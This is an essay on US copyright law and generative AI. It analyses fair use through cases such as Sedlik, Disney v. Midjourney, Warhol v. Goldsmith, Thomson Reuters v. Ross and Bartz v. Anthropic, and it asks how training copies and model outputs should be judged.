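The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses a two-step similarity test. In the first, "extrinsic" step, the court compares particular protected features of the two works, often with help from experts. In the second, "intrinsic" step, jurors rely on their overall impression. The second step comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. Anyone could use most of the cards' features individually, but the judges found the cards as wholes similar "in total concept and feel".

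On 2 January, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the jury's verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). Two of the three judges wrote separately to criticise the intrinsic test, according to *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case* by Glaser Weil, the law firm that sought the rehearing for Sedlik. On 9 June, Chief Judge Murguia's order in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) vacated the panel's opinion and sent the appeal to a larger group of the court's judges. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged those judges in late September to abandon the intrinsic test. They had not ruled by early December.

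Judging works by their overall impression can help either side. Jurors found Kat Von D not liable for a close imitation because they felt it was different, while the owner of the greeting cards won even though most of the cards' elements were free for anyone to use. Perhaps this is why copyright owners disagree about the test. The MPA, the film studios' trade association, whose members include Disney and Universal, opposed Sedlik. It argued in its brief in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) that the test has worked for decades and that courts know it well.

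### Why appearance cannot settle training

To use Parker's method, a judge needs a new work and someone who might look at it, and training provides neither. The picture file that a developer downloads looks exactly like the original. Diffusion training then adds random noise to the picture, which changes its appearance greatly, but nobody would call the result a new aesthetic, and nobody is meant to look at it.

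The appearance of the finished model's weights can't show whether they contain a copy of the photograph, let alone whether the developer has given it new meaning. The developer could point out that the weights look nothing like a photograph, but an encrypted film doesn't look like a film either, and it is still a copy.

Developers could make a better argument from the pictures that the model later produces, many of which are new, but it is hard to apply *Cariou* to them because the judges in that case compared each canvas with the photographs visible in it. A viewer can't tell from a generated picture of a harbour how Cariou's portrait of a man in a forest was changed. If the harbour resembles nothing in the training data, the output is probably lawful, but this does not mean that the developer gave Cariou's photograph new expression by copying it. Developers therefore have to defend training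 by its purpose.

By contrast, Parker's method is convenient for outputs because the judge does not need to know what anyone intended. That helps when the only human contribution was a short prompt.

### Three generated images

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a harbour at dusk in the style of a living painter known for thick outlines and orange skies. If the picture shares only those features with the painter's work, it uses the painter's style but no protected expression. Neither the user nor the model's provider is liable for the picture, so nobody needs a fair use defence and it doesn't matter whether the picture has a new meaning. The painter might still complain about the copies made in training.

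The answer changes if the model has also reproduced a particular boat or arrangement of figures from one of her paintings. In the Ninth Circuit, she might also argue that the output has the "total concept and feel" of her work. I expect that argument to fail if it relies on a style spread over a hundred canvases, because a jury has to compare the output with a specific work. It could succeed if the outlines, colours, subject and layout all matched a single painting.

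Suppose a user asks for Superman filling in a tax return. The picture may match no frame of any film, but Superman, like Snoopy, is protected as a character, so the output probably takes protected expression. Under *Cariou* alone, a weary Superman in smudged charcoal might have had a chance of counting as fair use. But sequels, comics and merchandise also put familiar characters in new scenes, so Easterbrook's objection applies fully here. Gilden and Greene describe a comparable case in which Judge Batts rejected a fair use defence for a novel about J. D. Salinger's Holden Caulfield at 76. The user has a better argument if the picture makes fun of Superman, for example by showing him unable to open a jar of pickles. A picture of him recommending the user's garage doesn't mock him, so that argument wouldn't apply.

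It is less clear who should answer for the picture. The user chose the character, but the provider's computers made the image, and the provider charged for it. American law offers three routes:

- Direct infringement: the defendant made or displayed the copy itself.
- Vicarious infringement: the defendant could control someone else's infringement and profited from it.
- Contributory infringement: the defendant encouraged or assisted someone else's infringement in a way that the law treats as blameworthy.

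A defendant can be vicariously or contributorily liable only if someone else infringed. In *Cariou*, the gallery could not be liable for the 25 works that the judges found fair, because Prince had done nothing unlawful in making them. Likewise, a provider is not liable in either of these ways if the user's Superman is a fair parody. But if a court decides that the provider made the picture, it may look at the provider's own purpose, which is to sell pictures on request, and the user's parody might then not help the provider.

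For the last image, suppose a user asks for a bearded man smoking among trees and receives something very close to Graham's photograph. The output takes protected expression, and a slight change of crop or colour would not excuse it, since adding Instagram frames did little to help Prince's defence. The user may never have heard of Graham. Ignorance is not a defence to infringement in American law, though it can reduce damages. But it makes the provider look like the more suitable defendant, because the user supplied only the idea of a bearded man smoking, which anyone may use, and the resemblance came from the model. If the user had uploaded Graham's photograph and asked for a copy, the user would bear most of the blame.

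What the user does with an output can matter too, because it may be only a stage on the way to a finished work, as the lawyer Randall McCarthy points out in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Someone who cuts up the near-copy of Graham's photograph and makes it a small part of a large collage may end up with something like Prince's 25 fair works. This argument helps the user much more than the provider, who has already delivered the near-copy. The same article suggests that owners will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, because similarity and fair use vary from picture to picture. That could be very slow when a service makes millions of pictures.

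### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

The Superman example is close to a real case. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, in the federal trial court in Los Angeles. Warner Bros. brought a similar suit, and Judge John Kronstadt approved joining the two that November, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. The studios object both to Midjourney copying their characters in training and to it distributing those characters to subscribers in images and videos (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*).

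In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the studios say that Midjourney itself reproduces and displays their works and is blaming its subscribers for its own conduct. They argue that if the court disagrees, Midjourney is still liable for vicarious and contributory infringement. They also complain that after they sued, Midjourney launched a tool that turns generated images into videos.

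Midjourney pleads fair use and says that its users are responsible for any infringement. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that Midjourney compares its training to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques through practice. The company also says that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. The comparison with human learning may help Midjourney defend its training, and it fits the harbour picture well. It is little help in defending images of the characters, because a person who has learned to draw Superman still can't sell drawings of him without permission.

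The parties have spent much of 2026 arguing over evidence. Midjourney wanted the studios to reveal the prompts that had not generated any of the material in the complaint, but the court refused its request in June. Those prompts could have helped show whether users cause the infringement. That view would be stronger if the studios had needed fifty attempts to get one recognisable character, and weaker if the word "superhero" was enough. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney also asked to see how the studios use AI themselves, lost on that as well, and sought a review of the ruling.

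The studios have had more success in getting evidence from Midjourney. On 29 September Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The lawyers should then be able to see how many pictures of the studios' characters Midjourney used, though that won't settle whether the use was lawful.

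Midjourney's most promising move so far is to dispute that it is liable for its users' infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement in *Cox v. Sony*. In July Midjourney asked Kronstadt to throw out the contributory claim on that basis, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Midjourney argues that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios do not allege any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

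The studios argued in August that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney replied that the studios had alleged only conclusions and the conduct of third parties (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). No decision on the motion had appeared by early December.

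An early ruling against the chipmaker NVIDIA suggests how a contributory infringement claim can survive. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA allegedly supplied scripts with its AI toolkit that downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. The judge let the claim proceed because of those scripts, not because people could misuse the toolkit as a whole. The studios would have a stronger claim against Midjourney if they could identify something equally specific in its service.

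Midjourney's comparison of itself to an internet provider also has limits. Cox carried its customers' data, and the makers of the first video recorders sold a machine and never saw the tapes, but Midjourney's system makes each picture at the subscriber's request. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* contrasts private copying with video recorders with AI services that can produce works, distribute them worldwide and charge for them. The studios also say that the motion does not address their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins the motion, it will still need a separate fair use argument to answer the claim that it copied the characters itself.

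## What each particular use is for

In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, decided on 18 May 2023, the Supreme Court told judges to look less at how a new work appears and more at what each particular use of it is for. Courts might therefore reach different answers for a museum and a magazine that use the same picture. This approach is easier to apply to training than a comparison of appearances, because a developer has a purpose in copying even when nobody sees the copy. But the result can depend on how that purpose is described.

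### One photograph and sixteen pictures

In 1981 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a studio portrait of the musician Prince on assignment for *Newsweek*, which did not publish it. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the portrait as a reference for an illustration to accompany an article about Prince's sudden fame. The licence allowed the illustration to appear in one issue only, with a credit to Goldsmith. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who took the head from the photograph and made a purple silkscreen.

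Warhol then made 15 more pictures from the same photograph without telling Goldsmith. After his death in 1987, the Andy Warhol Foundation took over the rights to all 16 works, known as the Prince Series. When Prince died in 2016, *Vanity Fair*'s publisher, Condé Nast, paid the Foundation $10,000 to put one of them, "Orange Prince", on the cover of a tribute magazine. Goldsmith received no payment or credit, and said she first learned of the series when she saw the cover.

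Goldsmith told the Foundation that it had infringed her copyright. The Foundation sued, asking a court to declare that it had not, and she counterclaimed. A trial judge ruled for the Foundation in 2019, reasoning that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into a larger-than-life icon. The Second Circuit reversed in 2021 and warned judges not to act as art critics. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Foundation disputed only the first fair use factor, and Goldsmith had dropped all her claims except those about the 2016 licence and similar future licences.

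### How the majority reasoned

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for seven of the nine justices, who ruled for Goldsmith. Her reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Identify the use that the owner objects to. Here it was the Foundation's licence to Condé Nast in 2016, rather than Warhol's work in his studio in 1984.
2. Compare the purpose of that use with the purpose of the original. Goldsmith licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines that were running stories about him, and *People* paid her $1,000 for one in 2016. The Foundation licensed "Orange Prince" for the same purpose.
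3. Ask how large the difference is. Copyright owners already control derivative works, which "transform" the original in some sense, so a fair use has to differ by more than that.
4. Weigh the difference against the commercial character of the use. Making money does not rule out fair use, but a commercial user needs a larger difference in purpose.
5. If the purposes nearly match and the use is commercial, ask whether the user had some other justification for copying.

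The Foundation justified the use by arguing that Warhol's series shows how celebrity dehumanises people. Sotomayor was willing to assume that it does, but she said that this message did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph and that the Foundation had no other good reason for needing the photograph. She contrasted the series with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. The company designed its label to sell soup. Warhol painted the label for a different purpose, to comment on mass consumption, and he could hardly have done so without it.

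In the third step, the Court answers Easterbrook's objection about derivative works. This settles the easy cases, such as film adaptations. But Sotomayor did not say how much more difference fair use requires, so judges must still decide that case by case.

### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the majority and explained in a separate opinion how narrow the question was. The statute refers to the purpose and character of "the use", which he read as the use that the copyright owner is challenging. A court therefore need not decide what Warhol intended or whether his picture has a new aesthetic. Gorsuch added that the Foundation might have a good defence if it showed the picture in a non-profit museum or printed it in a book about twentieth-century art.

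Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, argued in dissent that the majority had stopped caring about creativity. The test in *Campbell* was whether the copier had added new expression, meaning or message, and in her view Warhol plainly had. She pointed out that a magazine editor would not treat the photograph and the silkscreen as interchangeable. Artists have always worked from earlier art, as Francis Bacon did when he based his screaming popes on a Velázquez portrait. Kagan feared that the ruling would "stifle creativity of every sort", because most artists sell their work and so have a commercial purpose.

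Justice Kagan was right that a magazine editor would care whether he got Warhol's portrait or Goldsmith's photograph, but this proves less than she wanted. An editor also cares which of two photographs of Prince he gets, and still expects to pay for whichever one the magazine prints. Her stronger argument was that the majority's conclusion depended largely on how it described the purpose. The purposes match if both pictures exist to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, but differ if Goldsmith wanted to show what Prince looked like and Warhol wanted to show what fame does to a face, and neither description is false.

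The Court expressed no opinion on whether Warhol infringed by making the other 15 works, or on whether anyone may exhibit or sell the originals. That omission matters for AI because training takes place at the making stage, before any customer receives anything. *Warhol* concerned a finished picture that went to a customer and visibly contained Goldsmith's photograph. The decision requires judges to examine each use separately, but it does not address the purpose of a copy made as a step in a process.

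### A search engine for lawyers

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, considered that question in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Its ruling of 29 September was the first by an American appeals court on copying for AI training. The facts below come from Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to find court decisions. Anyone may copy the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. In a decision about a burst pipe, a headnote might read, "A landlord must repair plumbing within a reasonable time." Each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

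Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in plain language and get relevant passages from about ten million court decisions. The program first had to learn which passages answer which questions, so Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write examples.

LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, because the headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame a question. In the plumbing example, the writer would turn the headnote into a question about the landlord's duty, and the "great" answer would usually be the passage Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross converted the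 memos into a form a computer could read and trained its program on them. Customers saw only passages from the decisions, not the memos or the headnotes.

Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, its executives hoped Ross would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the following year because of the cost of the lawsuit, as the consultant Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

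Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the trial court, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide whether the use was fair. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) withdrew most of that ruling and decided for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court decisions, and found that for 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the decision, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

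Bibas added that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as Frankfurt Kurnit's blog noted. The Third Circuit made the same point. Ross's program only returned text that judges had already written.

### Why the training step did not save Ross

Ross tried to focus the appeals judges on the training. Its second question to them (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*) was whether fair use protects the "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". On that description, Ross had a good case, because Westlaw publishes headnotes for lawyers to read and Ross used them to train a program.

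The judges were more interested in the product. At the hearing in June, they repeatedly asked Ross's lawyer how it differed from Westlaw, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Asks How Legal Tech AI Tool Differed From Westlaw*. In their decision, as Brinsa quotes it, they accepted that the training step "arguably" made a slight difference, but found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross copied them to build a service that does the same.

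The court closely followed *Warhol* and treated training as a means to an end. The first fair use factor concerns why Ross copied the headnotes. Ross copied them to train a program, so its reason for wanting that program also matters. The evidence of that reason was unusually clear because Ross had advertised it. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes, so the two companies' uses would have overlapped even if the court had described the purpose as training a legal search tool.

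Because the two purposes were so close, Ross had to justify its copying, and the court wrote, in a passage Brinsa quotes, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." LegalEase's writers could have drafted their questions from the ten million court decisions Ross already had. Ross relied on the software cases and the Google Books case, but the judges distinguished both. In the software cases, programmers could reach the parts of the code that anyone may use only by copying it. Google's search tool could send readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw.

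The other factors did little for Ross. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped it slightly. Ross also said that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, so Ross must have been counting more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. The court also found that Ross's conduct counted against it, to the extent that good faith still matters. Leval thought it should not matter. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one employee had posed as a lawyer in solo practice.

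The best objection to the ruling is that Ross's customers never saw any part of the headnotes. Sag (2025) makes this criticism in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, and finds Bibas's decision puzzling because Bibas himself acknowledged that the service gave users only court decisions. In *Warhol*, by contrast, Condé Nast's readers saw an orange version of Goldsmith's photograph. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, quotes a similar complaint that Bibas ignored the precedents on plagiarism detectors and book search engines, which also copy whole works without showing them to users. The Third Circuit discussed some of those precedents, but it still went further than *Warhol* by holding that a product can share a work's purpose without containing any of the work.

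### Building codes on a website

In April 2026 the same court had sided with UpCodes, a for-profit website that copied far more. ASTM is a non-profit organisation that writes technical standards, such as those for building materials. Governments often make such standards part of the law by referring to them in building codes. UpCodes posted some of ASTM's standards in full so that people could read them, and ASTM asked a court in Pennsylvania to stop it.

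The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit agreed that UpCodes would probably win on fair use. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that the trial judge found it transformative to publish the standards to give the public access to the law, even though UpCodes partly wanted to make money. The judge also found that copying the standards whole was reasonable because the law had adopted them whole, and that the evidence of market harm was "at best equivocal". Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals judges also pointed to a 2023 ruling in Washington against ASTM in a similar dispute. The decision was preliminary, so UpCodes could still lose.

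Necessity explains much of why UpCodes fared better than Ross, even though UpCodes showed complete works to anyone with a browser and Ross showed no headnotes to anyone. Nobody can tell a builder what the law requires without reproducing the standard that the law has adopted. Ross argued that its service would widen access to the law, but the argument failed, roughly because headnotes are not the law and Ross could have given lawyers access to the law without them.

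How the judges described the purposes also matters. They saw different purposes because, in their description, ASTM writes standards to tell an industry how to do something well, while UpCodes posted them to tell the public what the law demands. But a builder who wants to know how thick a beam must be could look it up in either place, and a judge who began with the builder might have concluded that UpCodes and ASTM were doing the same thing.

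### How the two sides read the ruling

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). It has also filed a brief against OpenAI in New York, arguing that AI training has no transformative purpose and that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use rulings AI companies rely on (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

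The argument that *Warhol* weakens earlier fair use rulings is convincing for rulings like *Cariou*, which treated a new aesthetic as nearly enough for fair use. It is less convincing for rulings about search tools, because those depended on a different purpose, which is what matters under *Warhol*. Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Warhol* cited the Google Books decision with approval.

The Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for writers who want their work to reach a wide public, attacked the ruling from the other side. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) complains that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and got "merger" wrong. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because protecting the sentence would in effect protect the idea. There may be few good ways to state a rule about landlords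 and plumbing in 800 characters, especially for editors told to stay close to the judge's words. If the headnotes had merged with the law they describe, Ross would not have needed a fair use defence.

The 2,243 headnotes are not the best examples for this argument, since Bibas chose them because their wording differed from that of the decisions. Each one shows that there were at least two ways to make the point, but not that there were many, so the objection still has some force.

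A generative AI company cannot directly infer from this whether it will win. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed the main differences between Ross's case and those about generative AI: Ross's system generated nothing, legal summaries are not very creative, and Ross competed directly with the company it copied from. The first difference could help either side. A model that produces new text or pictures does more with its training data than Ross did, which favours the developer. But a generative model can sometimes reproduce a song, while Ross's program could not show a customer a headnote, and this favours the copyright owner.

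The case may also continue. The court gave Ross until 3 November to ask for a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026), and the company has reportedly said it intends to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

### One stock photograph, described three ways

Suppose a photographer offers a picture of a beekeeper lifting a honeycomb out of a hive through a stock agency. Magazines and websites pay a fee to use it when they need a picture of a beekeeper. A developer copies the picture and its caption without paying and uses them to train an image generator that it sells by subscription. Under the first fair use factor, a court considers the purpose of the developer's copying.

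The developer's engineers might say that they copied the photograph to adjust the model's weights, but that describes their method and not their reason for using it. On that description, the use looks highly transformative, because showing people a beekeeper has almost nothing in common with helping a program correct its guesses about random noise. But the same would be true of all training. Ross also used the headnotes to adjust a program, so it should have won easily. A factory making pirate DVDs could say just as truthfully that its purpose was to press tiny pits into plastic. The Third Circuit was right to look beyond the method.

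The developer's lawyers would probably prefer to say that the copy was made to build a general tool. Subscribers use the generator for wedding invitations, game characters and sketches of new kitchens, and few of them ask for pictures of beekeepers. Described this way, the purpose still differs a good deal from the photographer's, though the two overlap. A court might well call the use transformative and then weigh that against the subscription income. The judge in *Bartz* took a similarly broad view of the purpose of training Claude on books.

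This description is more honest than the first, but under it a developer would benefit from making its product broader. If Ross had added recipes, tax advice and a poetry generator to its legal search, its purpose would have become "building a general assistant", and the headnotes would have been a tiny part of it. Law firms could still have replaced Westlaw with Ross, so the added features do not seem to excuse copying the headnotes.

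The photographer would say that the developer copied the photograph to supply illustrations. The editor of a gardening website, who used to pay the agency, now types "beekeeper lifting a honeycomb" into the model and uses the image it generates. The photograph and the generated image are as close in purpose as Goldsmith's portrait and "Orange Prince". The use is commercial, so the developer needs a justification for copying, and under *Ross* it isn't enough that copying was easier than paying for photographs or taking new ones.

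This description also has a problem. If the generated beekeeper shares only its subject with the photograph, the generator competes with the photographer as any other photographer of beekeepers does, and copyright has never prevented that. Unlike a rival photographer, though, the developer did copy the photograph. *Ross* goes beyond *Warhol* on whether that copy should make the developer responsible for the competition. A judge who disliked the result could limit *Ross* to its facts, especially that the company set out to replace the service it had copied from.

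### Choosing the description

*Warhol* gives some help in choosing between these descriptions, because it focuses on the particular use of a particular work. What the developer wanted from this photograph, or at least from photographs of this kind, therefore matters more than the range of the whole product. For a stock photograph, that favours the photographer's description, provided that the generator does supply stock images. Advertisements would be good evidence that it does. A developer that promises customers they will never pay for a stock photograph again has described its purpose, much as Ross did.

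The same method could give a different answer for another picture in the same training set. A family's holiday snapshot from a blog was never for sale as an illustration, and a hospital's X-ray exists to help with a diagnosis. An image generator does not do the job of either. So a single training run might be transformative for some works and barely transformative for others. That follows from Leval's rule that courts must examine each taking separately, but it would be awkward for a developer with two billion pictures and for any lawyer trying to bring one lawsuit for all the pictures' owners.

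It also matters who is training the model. A university group might copy the beekeeper photograph to study how a neural network represents insects, and never offer the model to anyone. Its files would be identical to the commercial developer's, but its research purpose would give it a better defence, much as Gorsuch's museum would have had a better defence than Condé Nast for the same picture. The case is harder if the group later sells the model. In *Warhol*, the Court could judge the 2016 licence separately from the work of 1984 because "Orange Prince" still contained the photograph. If a model contains no copy of the beekeeper photograph, its later sale may not be a new use of the photograph, and a court would have to decide whether the original research purpose was genuine.

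One objection to choosing the description this way is that it makes the first factor look like the fourth. Asking whether a customer would use the generator in place of the photograph is close to asking about market harm, so the same fact could count twice against the developer. Sotomayor accepted some overlap because she thought a copy with the same purpose is more likely to replace the original, but the first factor would add nothing if the two overlapped completely.

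The next important ruling on this may come from Judge Stein, who is overseeing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The companies say their models "learn" from books and articles rather than reproduce them. The publishers say the copying results in products that compete with their work. Both could be true, because the first claim is about training and the second is about what the companies sell.

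Judge Stein does not have to follow the Third Circuit. But if OpenAI describes its purpose as learning language, he could reply, as he did to Richard Prince in *Graham*, that many other works would have served equally well.

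## Copying that no audience sees

OpenAI bases most of its defense on cases that don't involve appropriation art. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief against a group of authors, cites *Blanch v. Koons* on three pages but never cites *Cariou v. Prince*. It relies throughout on a 2015 ruling about Google's search tool for books, and also cites cases about video games and plagiarism software. In most of those cases, someone copied whole works but showed the public little or nothing of them.

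Lawyers use two terms for copying that no audience sees. Intermediate copying is a step in a larger process. Non-expressive use means copying a work to extract facts or patterns from it, not to convey its expression. The two often occur together, but a film studio that photocopies a novel for its screenwriters makes intermediate copies without making a non-expressive use, because the film conveys the novel's plot and characters to an audience. A linguist who scans a thousand novels to count how often they mention rain makes a non-expressive use of them.

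Cases about copying that no audience sees are the main alternative to the art cases as precedent for AI training. A developer is in a weak position if the judge asks whether training comments on the original or gives it a new look, but starts from a much better one if the judge asks whether anyone received the author's expression.

### From video games to book search

Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It bought three Sega games, copied their code and compared printouts of it to learn what a program needed to run on the console. It then wrote its own games, which contained almost none of Sega's code. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit found the copying fair because Accolade had no other way to discover those requirements, which copyright does not protect. The court reached this conclusion even though the new games competed with Sega's.

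The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning to Turnitin, a service that checks students' essays for plagiarism. Turnitin kept complete copies of essays by four high school students who objected, and compared later submissions with them, a use for which the quality of the writing didn't matter. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the court ruled that this was fair use because Turnitin used the essays only for comparison and did not replace them in any market.

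University libraries let Google scan millions of their books and pooled the scans in a digital library called HathiTrust. Someone who searched it for a word learned which pages contained it but saw no text. The Second Circuit called this search function transformative in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). The court also let the libraries give whole books to people who could not read print, but on the separate ground that serving those readers was a valid purpose.

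Google's own search tool showed snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten so that nobody could piece a book together. Leval, writing for the Second Circuit in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), found that the tool gave people information about books without providing a serious substitute for them, though he also said it tested the boundaries of fair use. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service whose clients could search television broadcasts and watch as many clips as they liked.

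*Google v. Oracle* (2021) fits this group less well, though AI developers often cite it. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform into its Android phone system so that programmers who knew Java could write Android apps without learning new commands. The copied lines were part of the finished product, so the copying was not intermediate. The Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use, largely because the code was functional and helped programmers create new software. An AI developer can use the decision to argue that its own copying made new works possible, but the decision offers little guidance on copies that nobody sees.

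### The argument for training

The argument that developers draw from these cases has four steps:

1. Copyright protects expression as an author conveys it to an audience.
2. Training copies convey no expression to anyone.
3. The finished weights hold patterns of language, and not the works themselves.
4. So training is fair unless the model's outputs repeat the works.

The Trump administration supports this conclusion. The US Department of Justice writes in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, that training "does not reveal anything to the public at all". Sag, who has written since 2009 about what he calls copy-reliant technology, says that this argument matches the non-expressive use cases, though the government does not use that term.

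Under the Copyright Act, copying can infringe even if no audience sees the copy. The Act lists the right to copy separately from the rights to distribute, perform and display a work, and it counts a file as a copy even if nobody opens it. If copying needed an audience, the right to copy would add little to the others. The Ninth Circuit said in *Sega* that intermediate copying can infringe even if the final product does not. The defendant, Accolade, won because it had a good enough reason to copy. A developer therefore has to defend hidden copying as fair use.

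Copying can infringe even if the public never sees the copies. The oil company Texaco bought scientific journals for its library, and its researchers photocopied articles for their own files. Leval, then a trial judge, found in 1992 that this infringed, and the Second Circuit agreed. But the researchers kept the articles to read, as any subscriber might. Nobody reads a training copy, so *Texaco* does not settle whether making one infringes.

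The second step is correct about the training copies themselves. The dispute is over whether a judge should also consider the model's outputs. The US Department of Justice says a judge should assess training and outputs as separate uses, so that harm from future outputs is irrelevant to training. Yet it also defends training by citing the stories, songs and film scripts that people write with the finished models. Those benefits come from outputs, so a judge who counts them should also count the harms from outputs. The Third Circuit took this broader view four weeks later in *Ross*, where it considered the product that Ross had trained its program to provide.

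For the third step, OpenAI points to how it tests its models. It keeps some text out of training and measures how well the model predicts it. A model that could only recite its training data would do badly, so a good score is evidence that the model has learned general patterns. But it may also have memorized some of the text it was trained on.

OpenAI explains in its brief how this can happen. A passage from a popular novel may appear hundreds of times in the training data, quoted in reviews and blog posts, and the model may learn it as it would a common saying such as "the grass is always greener". According to the company, nothing in this stage of training lets the model distinguish the two. OpenAI therefore removes repeated passages from its data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks outputs against a list of sequences its models tend to repeat. Removing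 duplicates reduces what a model memorises, but refusals and filters only stop users from seeing the memorised text. Researchers have tried to measure how much models retain, and the third step depends on what they find.

The four steps leave out a further difficulty. Accolade wanted the technical requirements in Sega's code, and Turnitin did not care how well a student wrote. But a language model learns from the way authors put words together, and its developer may choose books because they are well written. Developers can answer that nobody owns grammar, pacing or technique, even when a great novelist uses them. That answer is good but limited, and it makes training look less like the older cases. The developer is copying good writing to produce more good writing, which is closer than a list of page numbers to what the author's readers pay for.

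### What Judge Alsup accepted

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the fullest acceptance of the argument so far. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". He reached this conclusion while assuming, in the authors' favour, that Anthropic's models had memorised the books almost word for word, that the company valued the books for their creative expression, and that training would lead to an explosion of competing works.

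Anthropic won on training anyway, mainly because the authors alleged no infringing outputs. Alsup compared Anthropic's filters to Google's limits on snippets, and he was willing to excuse copies inside the model as long as they stayed there. His ruling therefore does not depend on the third step of the argument. He also said the authors would have a different case if infringing outputs reached users, which limits how much *Bartz* can help a developer whose model outputs song lyrics or pictures of Superman.

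The authors also argued that Anthropic had no need for their particular books. Alsup thought this was one of their stronger points, and accepted that the company could have used other books or paid staff to write examples of good prose. But training requires so much text that he considered the use of any one work "about as reasonable as the next". This is the best judicial support developers have when asked to give a specific reason for copying each work. It is in tension with *Ross*, in which the Third Circuit refused to accept ease as a justification for copying, though Alsup was not bound by that court and regarded generative AI as a different case.

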